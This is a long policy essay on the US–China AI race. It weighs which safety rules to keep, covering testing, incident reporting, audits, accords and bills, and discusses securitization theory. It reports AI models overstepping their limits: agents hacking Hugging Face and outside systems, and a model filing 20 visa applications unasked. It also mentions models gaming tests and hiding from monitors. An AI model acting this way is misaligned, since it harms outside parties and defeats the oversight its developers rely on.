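Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would have the United States resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Irving suggests that a single company could start with a limited pause. It would stop developing more capable models, move the staff to alignment and improving its products, and resume training if nobody followed. A country nine months ahead could try this for two months and still have at least seven months' lead, unless its rival sped up. A company three weeks ahead would lose first place, so it is much more likely to agree if the government makes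 its American competitors pause too.

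## Which rules can be dropped without raising the danger?

A government can approve power lines faster and still make a company wait before using a new model to help build the next one. The self-defeat objection applies only to removing safety-critical constraints, so its supporters need a way to tell these from rules that only cause delay. Advocates of racing need one too, because an emergency gives them no reason to drop a rule that protects the country from catastrophe.

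### Four questions about a rule

Four questions help to sort the rules:

1. Which failure does the rule prevent?
2. How bad would that failure be, and could people recover from it?
3. How much time does the rule cost?
4. Would something quicker do the same work?

A country that drops a rule saves the time needed to follow it but loses the protection it provides. If a quicker measure would provide the same protection, the country can save time without accepting the danger, so dropping the rule without replacing it would fail the necessity condition.

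A rule slows a project only by the time it adds to the whole schedule. If a company needs ten weeks to prepare a model for sale and a safety test takes six, running the test during the preparation causes no delay. A 12-week test started at the same time would delay the sale by two weeks.

Suppose, for illustration, that each month of delay raises the chance of a rival dominating by half a percentage point. A test that delays a model by two weeks then adds about a quarter of a point. If domination and loss of control are equally bad, the test is worth keeping when it lowers the chance of losing control by more than that. A building permit that takes a year adds six points and may do nothing to keep AI under control. Nobody knows the real figures, but rules differ so much that rough estimates are often enough to decide which to drop.

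### Operation Warp Speed and the Cutter vaccine

In May 2020 the US government started Operation Warp Speed, a programme to produce a COVID-19 vaccine in months instead of the usual years. A developer normally finishes one phase of human trials before paying for the next, and starts large-scale production only after trials show that the vaccine works. The programme let trial phases overlap, paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and backed several candidates in case some failed. Waiting at each stage had mainly protected investors' money, and the government could afford the losses.

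Vaccine developers still ran large trials, with about 30,000 people in Moderna's and about 44,000 in Pfizer's. AstraZeneca stopped its American trial for more than six weeks after a volunteer fell ill. In October the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for about two months of follow-up after the last dose, although President Trump wanted a vaccine before the November election. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later.

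Early production did lead to waste. In 2021 a factory in Baltimore contaminated up to 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, but tests caught the fault before anyone received them.

In 1955 the government dropped checks on the polio vaccine that had protected people. During the 1954 trials of Jonas Salk's vaccine, both the manufacturers and outside laboratories tested batches, and the manufacturers had to produce several consecutive batches free of live virus. The government licensed the vaccine on 12 April 1955, within hours of the trial results being announced. It then relied largely on the manufacturers' own records and did not require them to report failed batches.

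Cutter Laboratories, a Californian company, had thrown away some batches of its polio vaccine after finding live virus in them, but its tests missed the virus in others. The vaccine killed ten people and paralysed more than 160, including relatives and neighbours who caught polio from vaccinated children. In May the government suspended the national programme while it reviewed the manufacturers' methods. A duty to report failed batches would have taken Cutter almost no time and would have shown officials that its process was unreliable.

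AI companies could copy much of Operation Warp Speed by testing a model at several points during training and preparing the product while outsiders examine the finished model. If the model failed, they would lose the money they had spent on the launch. But an AI model, unlike a vaccine in a freezer, can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. A government can safely build a data centre before anyone has a safe model to run in it, but training a dangerous model before anyone knows how to contain it risks harm as well as money.

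### Seven rules for AI

The table gives rough answers for seven kinds of rule.

| Rule | Failure it prevents | Could people recover? | Time it costs | Quicker substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre and power permits | Pollution, high bills, an overloaded grid | Usually | Months or years | Deadlines for officials, pre-approved sites |
| Copyright limits | Companies use authors' work without paying | Yes, through compensation | Days for a notice, perhaps years for individual licences | Payment afterwards |
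| Pre-release testing | A dangerous model reaches the public | Perhaps not | Days to months | Automated tests, overlapping work |
| Incident reporting | Other companies repeat a failure | Depends on the failure | Hours of staff time | None needed |
| Protection of model weights | A rival or criminal steals the model | No, because nobody can recall a copy | Some delay in daily research | Better security tools |
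| Outside evaluators inside companies | A company misses or hides a danger | Depends on the danger | Little | None as good |
| Limits on AI that improves itself | Loss of control | Perhaps not | Weeks or months, on purpose | None known |

Permits are the easiest to speed up. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes opposition to data centres across the United States over electricity demand and power prices. These harms matter to people nearby, but companies can pay for new power stations and compensate neighbours. Trump has promised "massive contributions to communities", though a promise is weaker than a permit condition.

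Critics who think all racing is dangerous, such as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, could object that faster construction brings dangerous models sooner. An advocate of racing can answer that permit delays are a poor way to slow AI development, because they also hold back the computing power that safety researchers need and don't affect Chinese construction. Both points are sound. Speeding up permits is safest if rules on the models themselves stay in place.

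A government could let companies train on books without permission and make them pay the authors later, much as maritime law makes everyone whose property survives a storm share the loss of cargo thrown overboard. Some copyright rules would cause little delay anyway. A bill described by the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026) would make companies file a summary of the copyrighted works they used to train a model before releasing it. The summary would mainly help authors, though it might also help investigators find out where a model had learned something dangerous.

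Pre-release testing prevents much worse failures, but people dispute how well it works. Critics can point out that a model may pass only because it recognises the test, and that a bad test does harm if officials treat a pass as proof of safety. Supporters can reply that even crude tests find some faults, and that requiring them gives companies a reason to develop better ones. Timing also matters, since tests just before release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack, which was carried out mainly by a model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

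The clearest case is for keeping incident reporting. Even Warp Speed's large trials were too small to reveal very rare side effects. In April 2021 health officials paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after reports of six cases of an unusual clotting disorder among nearly seven million recipients. AI companies also need a way to learn from rare failures. In October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form. The department processed none of them. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported, in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, that the White House then told AI companies to disclose such incidents and fix the causes. The White House called this a national security obligation, but Aydogan (2026) notes in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*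 that it specified no penalties.

The main dispute is over what companies must report. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, was meant to replace state laws. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would count some incidents that harmed nobody, which the state laws don't, but it left out cases in which a model deceives people to evade its developer's controls, which the state laws include. A good rule would cover both, since the visa applications hurt nobody and a model that hides from its monitors may not have hurt anyone yet. Companies may fear that reporting will lead to lawsuits or reveal trade secrets. Aviation authorities deal with a similar fear by letting pilots report mistakes confidentially.

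Advocates of racing should especially want to protect model weights, because a theft could give China the lead. The disagreement is about how strict the protection should be. Researchers who need permission for every file will work more slowly, and security measures that keep out spies may also exclude independent safety researchers. Protecting the weights also does not stop distillation attacks, which need only a model's answers. A separate bill, which the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026) described in July, would let companies share information about such attacks.

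Outside evaluators would have caught the kind of problem that Cutter could keep to itself. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An evaluator who didn't answer to OpenAI could have taken those warnings further. Companies can object that more people would know their secrets, and Karpf doubts that evaluators would stay independent. Security checks and a public employer would reduce both problems. The evaluators' work need not delay a company unless they find something wrong.

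Limits on AI that improves itself are the hardest case because they are meant to slow development. Lifland estimates that Amodei's proposed waiting period would cause a delay of about two months. If each month of delay added a hypothetical half a percentage point to the chance of rival domination, the waiting period would add one point. If rival domination and losing control were equally bad, the waiting period would have to lower the chance of losing control by more than one point to reduce the overall danger.

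Advocates of racing can say that this rate is far too low for the final stretch. If AI is rapidly improving itself, a two-month delay could end the country's lead, and China might observe no limit. Critics can answer that rapid improvement also makes this period so dangerous, since a model might become much more capable before anyone has examined the previous version. Both sides should at least want to know how fast AI is improving itself. A bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides would direct the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to track this. The tracking would take developers little time, but it would protect people only if someone could act on the results.

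### From Biden's order to the AI Action Plan

On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It had required developers of the largest models to tell the government how they protected the models' weights and what their safety tests had found. Three days later, Trump signed an order directing agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and undo whatever conflicted with a policy of American "global AI dominance".

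The reporting duty did not require a developer to wait for approval, so dropping it saved little time and deprived the government of information about the most powerful models. A defender of the change could say that Biden's order was very long, covered many subjects besides catastrophic risk, and might have led to a licensing system. Those are reasons to review the order rule by rule, but Trump revoked all of it. In June 2026 he signed another order that set up a voluntary review of powerful models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* calls this a "full circle", although Biden's reporting duty had been compulsory.

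The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) sorts the rules more carefully. It calls for faster environmental reviews of data centres and power projects, and offers federal land for them. It also asks agencies to find and remove regulations that hold AI back. For safety, it recommends research into how models work and how to control them, government tests of the most capable models for national security risks, better security at data centres, and checks on who orders synthetic DNA that could help make a biological weapon.

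Most of the plan passes the four questions. Faster permits save a lot of time without weakening control of the models, and the safety research costs developers nothing. But the plan doesn't require developers to test their models or to stop if a test goes badly. It also suggests that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding money and give less to states with burdensome ones. It exempts "prudent" laws but doesn't explain how to recognise them, so a state that required incident reports could lose money along with one that regulated chatbots' opinions.

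### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
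2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board hears from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on what they find.

These measures would take the companies little time. The board committee is a sensible answer to the complaint that executives ignored warnings, because auditors could report to someone other than the executives. The accord also covers training, when a model may already be dangerous.

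But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks welcomed it as the companies "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called it only "a start", according to Basu. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups had already told the Senate that companies decide how far voluntary commitments go, and had asked for compulsory independent audits. As in the arrangement that failed in 1955, the companies decide how strict their own controls should be. An auditor could confirm that a company's monitoring works as designed even if the design is too weak. The accord also doesn't limit how fast AI may improve itself.

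The accord's supporters can fairly say that it moved faster than any law. On 3 December the companies and the White House task force agreed on deadlines for four of its goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls these the first deadlines under the accord. The companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Standards for their controls and reviews by their boards are due in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. In effect, the companies will hire the auditors before finishing the standards for the audit. That could save time, as overlapping trials did, if the auditors can later reject controls they have already seen.

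### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have someone evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act requires the least. It relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July version has since been revised. As *Congress moves at tech pace* explains, that version required anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report incidents, but required an annual independent audit only for companies with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Exempting smaller companies from audits is a sensible way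 to save time, because a small company that has not built a very powerful model has less need of one.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Approval protects the public more than a report does, but it can take much longer if the regulator has too few staff. It would also do little about models a company uses only internally, unless the regulator examines those too.

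The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, comes closest to covering the serious failures. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal use and before release. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gained abilities. It could also require human oversight of AI research, which could amount to a ban on fully automating that research. Developers would be liable if their models did unintended harm to others.

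Most of these measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost at once. The delay is a weakness because 18 months is a long time if AI is already speeding up its own development. Congress could shorten the wait by paying CAISI to hire evaluators and draft standards while it debates the bill. If the bill failed, the government would lose only what it had spent on salaries.

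### Do safety rules slow a country down?

Supporters of light regulation have some specific arguments. Compliance has fixed costs that hurt small companies most. A $5 million audit is half of one per cent of a $1 billion budget but half of a $10 million one. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, a supporter of the July bill praised it for sparing smaller firms "unnecessary federal red tape". Rules can also outlive the problem they were written for, and a company that has to satisfy many states at once may spend more on lawyers than on safety. If AI can find cures or repair software before criminals attack it, delay also harms people who will never know that a rule affected them.

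Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a law article, argues that cutting safety rules would still not bring security. Abiri calls the opposing view the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it depends on three assumptions:

1. A short burst of speed can produce a lasting lead.
2. Safety rules slow developers down enough to matter in the race.
3. Being first brings more security than hasty development takes away.

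Abiri disputes the first by pointing out how quickly China caught up. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of different models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. This happened even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power and attracted $109 billion in private investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. But models that users rate almost equally can differ more in difficult work, and in May 2026 Anthropic still put the American lead at several months or more.

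Abiri's best example on the burden of rules is the FDA. After a 1992 law let the agency charge drug companies fees and commit to deadlines, its median review time eventually fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. Abiri also cites a British scheme for testing new financial products under supervision, which cut the average time to approval by 40 per cent. These cases show that a government can often speed up a check by paying for more staff and setting clear deadlines. But checks can still be expensive, and Abiri admits that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest.

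China's record supports the same conclusion. Its 2023 rules required security assessments, and Baidu's chatbot waited about six months for approval. Abiri uses this to show that Chinese developers are regulated, but it also shows that a rule can cause long delays. Once the paperwork was standard, most leading Chinese models received approval within weeks. China had also dropped a plan to license every such service in advance, so its government too was trying to keep some checks without losing too much speed.

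The self-defeat objection attacks the third assumption. Abiri argues that hasty development would make cyberattacks easier in the near term, then make biological weapons easier to build, and eventually make loss of control more likely. Much of this depends on which rules a government drops. Quicker permits for power lines would not help anyone make a biological weapon, but dropping checks on DNA orders might.

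Abiri's point about short leads also bears on whether there is an emergency. If rivals always catch up within months, a Chinese lead would be as brief as an American one, and the United States would have less to fear from coming second. Aschenbrenner answers that a few months could be decisive during an intelligence explosion. Abiri's figures come from a period of more ordinary progress, so they can't be used to refute him. But if those months would be so important, a mistake in controlling AI would also be hardest to correct then. Keeping the limits on self-improvement would therefore put the United States at the greatest disadvantage in the race, but dropping them would also be more dangerous than dropping any other rule.

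## Why do emergency arguments overlook dangers a state creates itself?

A government will keep limits on self-improving AI during a race only if it takes the danger from its own AI as seriously as the danger from its rival. If it leaves out one danger, it will get the comparison wrong, however carefully it weighs the other. Officials and voters usually find the rival easier to fear, and political scientists who study how issues become matters of national security have an explanation for this.

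### How an issue becomes an emergency

Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in a 1998 book, and *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) describes its parts. Someone with authority declares that something valuable, usually the nation, faces a threat to its existence. If an audience, such as a legislature or the public, accepts the claim, the speaker can take steps that ordinary politics would not allow.

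After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush declared a war on terrorism. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks, giving the government much wider powers to search and monitor people. The attacks killed almost 3,000 people. Road accidents killed about 42,000 Americans that year, but nobody proposed suspending ordinary law to prevent them.

A successful securitization shows only that the audience believed the speaker. The threat may be real, exaggerated or imaginary. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva also points out that scholars of securitization tend to regard security talk as a failure of normal politics. They may therefore be too quick to suspect it. Their theory can help explain why people overlook a danger, but showing that the danger exists requires other evidence.

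### Why an enemy is easier to fear

The table applies the theory to the two dangers in an AI race.

| Part of the theory | Rival domination | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Who raises the alarm | Defence officials, intelligence agencies, companies | Researchers, many of whom work for AI companies |
| What needs protection | The nation | Humanity, including the rival |
| Where the threat comes from | A foreign government | Technology built at home |
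| Who has to accept the claim | Congress and voters | Congress, voters and foreign governments |
| Which measures follow | More money and fewer limits for AI developers | Limits on AI developers, agreements with the rival |

An official who warns about China can point to a government with an army and ambitions, but one who warns about loss of control cannot name anyone who wants it to happen. To show how AI could do harm without malice, Rendall and colleagues quote the physicist Stephen Hawking's comparison with someone who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric plant. The people building the AI are also the official's fellow citizens, and most of them mean well.

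The organisation best placed to notice the danger often runs the programme that creates it, and may lose that programme if it gives a warning. It can expect a bigger budget if it warns about a foreign enemy instead. The US Atomic Energy Commission made the country's nuclear weapons and was also responsible for protecting the public from radiation. It carried out the Nevada tests and assured people living downwind that they were safe. Congress broke it up in 1974, partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

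Secrecy then excludes people who might object. In October 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test, the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission unanimously opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Most of them feared it would be a weapon of genocide. The debate was secret, so the public knew little about it. In January 1950 President Truman asked his advisers whether the Soviet Union could build such a bomb, and when they said it could, he went ahead. Four years later the commission took away the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had chaired the scientists' committee, after hearings that dwelt on his opposition to the bomb.

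Truman may still have been right. Soviet scientists were already working on a hydrogen bomb, and a public debate might have reached the same decision. But he decided very quickly because a rival could build the bomb, which did not answer the scientists who opposed it because of what the weapon itself would do.

Governments can recognise dangers in their own work. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government began a three-year pause in funding for certain experiments that might make influenza and some other viruses more dangerous. Stopping was probably easier because no one was claiming that America had to finish these experiments before China did.

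### Protecting humanity or the nation

Buzan and Wæver later used the word macrosecuritization for claims about a threat to a group much larger than one nation, such as all humanity. For example, a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety called for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war.

The political scientist Nathan Sears studied why such claims often fail. In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) called for security policy centred on humanity's survival. In his later thesis, he asked why the great powers had agreed to treat some dangers, but not others, as threats to everyone's existence. According to the tribute *Nathan Sears*, they agreed about nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter, but not about international control of atomic energy, a ban on nuclear weapons, climate change, biodiversity loss or AI.

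As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells summarise his answer, the powers may be able to agree if they think mainly about humanity, but if they think mainly about national security, rivalry leads each to put its own power first. People usually put the nation first, and Buzan and Wæver suggest this is because they identify more strongly with a group that faces a clear outsider, which humanity lacks.

The attempt to control atomic energy shows how this can happen. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to manage all dangerous nuclear work, and offered to give up its own bombs once controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto over punishments. Each government could say that it wanted to save humanity, but neither would accept a period in which the other had the advantage.

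The size of the sacrifice required of the great powers may explain Sears's pattern as well as framing does. Non-proliferation mostly restricts countries that do not yet have nuclear weapons, and a nuclear power has little need for biological weapons. Controlling atomic energy or giving up fossil fuels would have required the great powers to sacrifice far more. If this is the main reason for the pattern, describing AI as a threat to humanity will not achieve much by itself, because a country that stops developing superintelligence gives up something it considers very valuable.

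National security can also be a reason for restraint. The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, partly to discourage its adversaries from acquiring them, and a treaty banning the weapons followed in 1972. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, cite the treaty as evidence that fear of extreme danger can produce agreements. An advocate of racing could also cite the treaty in support of their view, because the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built a huge biological weapons programme.

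Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the effect of securitization depends less on whom a government wants to protect than on what it names as the threat and how it responds. For example, if the United States makes AI companies guard their model weights from China, this also guards the weights from terrorists. Lewis-Jones (2025) similarly argues in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* that national security thinking about nuclear weapons has obscured the survival of humanity, but that efforts to protect humanity will succeed only if states see them as serving their own security. A warning that American AI could destroy the United States is therefore likely to persuade more officials than a warning about humanity.

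### How the bomb became permanent

Even a government that recognises a danger it created may do so too late. Matthew Rendall's *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) examines how the world came to adopt nuclear weapons and why it still has them. He summarises the argument in a forum post, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*.

When the atomic bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity. Leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control or even a world government, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people understood the danger, armies and alliances had come to depend on the weapons. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects.

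Rendall's other reason is that nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer but much worse. Each generation gets most of the benefit and passes much of the risk on to later ones. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, a president has a 92 per cent chance of serving eight years without one, but the chance of one within a century is about 63 per cent. Surveys during the Cold War found that many Americans thought a nuclear war might well kill them, yet few named it as one of the country's biggest problems. They saw it as a worry for the distant future, or as something they could do nothing about.

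Rendall concludes that nuclear deterrence will eventually fail, but this depends on the annual risk staying roughly constant. If the annual risk began at 1 per cent and halved every decade, the total risk would never go above about 18 per cent. His explanation of why leaders put off dealing with the danger would still hold, since even a falling risk is easy to leave to a successor.

He thinks AI may follow the same pattern, and quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's image of companies climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top. A company that has survived ten rungs may feel safer than it did at the start, although the next rung could be the one that explodes.

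The comparison is weaker if the danger from AI ends once somebody has built an aligned superintelligence, because nuclear weapons remain dangerous for as long as they exist. Rendall doubts that AI is so different, since alignment may be a long, untidy process and a solution may not last. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, by Uchaev and Kvartalnov, also focuses on time. In the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987 to 1992, policymakers tended to "eternalize" the threat, treating it as a lasting condition instead of something to end.

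### Who built the story of a race with China?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, and three co-authors have traced how American companies and officials came to speak of a race with China. One of them presents their findings in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. American fears of losing the race began in 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch.

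Others have used the race in similar ways.

| Who | How they used the race | What they stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, 2018 | Told the Senate that restricting American innovation would let Chinese companies get ahead | Less regulation after a scandal over Facebook users' data |
| Palantir and Scale AI | Urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI | Military contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million |
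| Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | Paid for a website that said a Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | No compulsory safety tests for AI companies it invests in |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the AI Action Plan | Faster data-centre construction, looser copyright rules |
| Nvidia | Argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Chip sales abroad, including to China |

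Nvidia and Anthropic both want America to win, but Nvidia concludes that the government should loosen controls on chips, while Anthropic concludes that it should tighten them. Since the goal can support either policy, it is a poor guide to choosing between them. Talk of winning is also popular with both parties. Abiri quotes Republican senator Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Maria Cantwell, who both spoke of beating China at a hearing in May 2025.

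Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race for global dominance a fiction, at least in origin, because China was not taking part. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he writes that "the race to AGI that exists is between predominantly US-headquartered companies". Rendall and colleagues compare the industry's lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with inside information exaggerated a foreign threat. In the late 1950s, for instance, many American officials believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but satellite photographs in 1961 showed that it had only a handful.

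Describing AI development as a race could also help cause one. The China specialist Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, whose first line described a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. A Chinese official who dismissed the risk of losing control of AI in order to catch up with America would be making the same mistake as an American official who dismissed it to compete with China.

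### Many people sincerely fear China

Showing who gains from a belief doesn't show that it is false. A company that sells burglar alarms gains when people fear burglars, but there may still be burglars in the neighbourhood. Claims about Chinese chip smuggling and the copying of American models need to be checked against the evidence, whoever makes them. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, by Graylin, criticises American strategy but accepts that both the competition and the concerns behind it are genuine.

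Some advocates have also taken positions that cost American companies money. Many national security experts objected when the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to resume selling its H20 chip to China in 2025, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). Senior Biden officials spoke of the race in private as well as in public, telling Axios reporters that they had calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead. Soon after his essay appeared, Aschenbrenner started a fund that invests in chips and data centres. He therefore stood to gain if people believed him, but someone who sincerely expected superintelligence would probably make the same investments.

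Transformer accepts that some advocates are true believers. Its own main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supported two of the research organisations that Transformer thinks shaped Biden's policy towards China. Since almost everyone in this debate has some interest, motives are a reason to check a claim independently, especially if it rests on information that only a company or an intelligence agency has.

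### Do security writers ignore loss of control?

People who think about national security do sometimes mention loss of control, so the theory would be wrong if it meant that they never do. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns against gambling on double-digit risks of losing control, and two of its co-authors did much to spread the idea of a race. Eric Schmidt led the commission that warned of China's progress in 2021, and Alexandr Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that America must win "the AI War". IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* states that a misaligned American superintelligence could disempower both the United States and China.

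The American government has also begun to treat its own industry's AI as a security matter. In October 2026 it demanded incident reports, which it described as a national security obligation, although no foreign enemy was involved.

Other writers mention the danger but give it little weight. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes a scenario in which officials worry that AIs might "go rogue" but continue for fear of losing to China, and calls the scenario speculative science fiction. The Biden officials who spoke to Axios were concerned about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but said China mattered most. Despite this focus on China, Biden issued an executive order that required developers to report their safety tests.

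Officials can also describe a danger their own state creates as a foreign one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in 2026 that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any country except the United States set the global standard. But a weak American standard could also lead to loss of control. In early October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite progress at a summit with Xi, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

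Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tried to measure such differences in 25 documents and statements from government, experts and the press. They labelled passages by theme. Military themes made up 10.7 per cent of the labels in a report by Schmidt's commission and 1.6 per cent in Biden's order. Regulation made up 3.3 per cent in the report and 20.3 per cent in the order. The report mentioned China 696 times. But the commission's job was to study national security, and the figures do not measure how much attention the report gave to losing control of American AI.

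A more direct test would be to check whether documents that recommend speed mention loss of control, estimate how much speed adds to that risk, and make their advice depend on keeping it low. The recommendation for a new Manhattan Project fails the third part because it attached no safety condition to the money. Aschenbrenner does better, because he discusses the danger at length and wants part of the American lead used for safety work. The evidence suggests that people who favour speed often know about loss of control but seldom let it change their plans.

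### When AI safety is the emergency

People who fear losing control of AI can make emergency claims too. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Time* magazine that governments should ban large training runs and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, citing a 2019 paper by Bostrom, warn that a government might introduce mass surveillance to stop people from developing destructive technologies. Such measures have to meet the same conditions as a reckless race.

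Suppose an air strike on a Chinese data centre would lower the chance of losing control by three percentage points but carry a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war. If the two disasters are equally bad, the strike does more harm than good. If loss of control is twice as bad, the strike is better than doing nothing, because it averts six units of harm and risks five, where one unit is a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war. But suppose inspections backed by sanctions would lower the chance of losing control by two points with almost no risk of war. The strike then averts only two more units of harm than the inspections and adds five, so it fails Lazar's test of necessity. These numbers are invented, but anyone who proposes a strike needs to make the same comparison.

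Mass surveillance, like an AI race, could defeat its own purpose. It might catch someone building a dangerous AI, but it would also give a future dictator the means to watch everyone. Inspecting data centres is less intrusive, so the case for mass surveillance would be stronger only if people could build superintelligence without data centres.

Even a measure that harms nobody directly can do harm indirectly. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that talk of extinction draws money, attention and rules away from people AI already harms, for example through automated weapons or weak protection at work. A pause on AI development would delay useful medicines, and a pause by one careful company might only hand the lead to a careless one. Supporters of a pause, like advocates of racing, therefore have to show that their policy would reduce the danger.

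Most safety rules need no emergency to justify them. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that governments routinely require drug and aircraft companies to report their tests. Requiring the same of AI companies would be an ordinary limit, and the exception would be to exempt them because of China. Registering and controlling every AI system above a certain capability would go further, and would probably require people to accept that there was an emergency. Wæver warned in 1993 that states could use security claims to expand their power without good reason, so a law that created such controls should expire unless the legislature renewed it.
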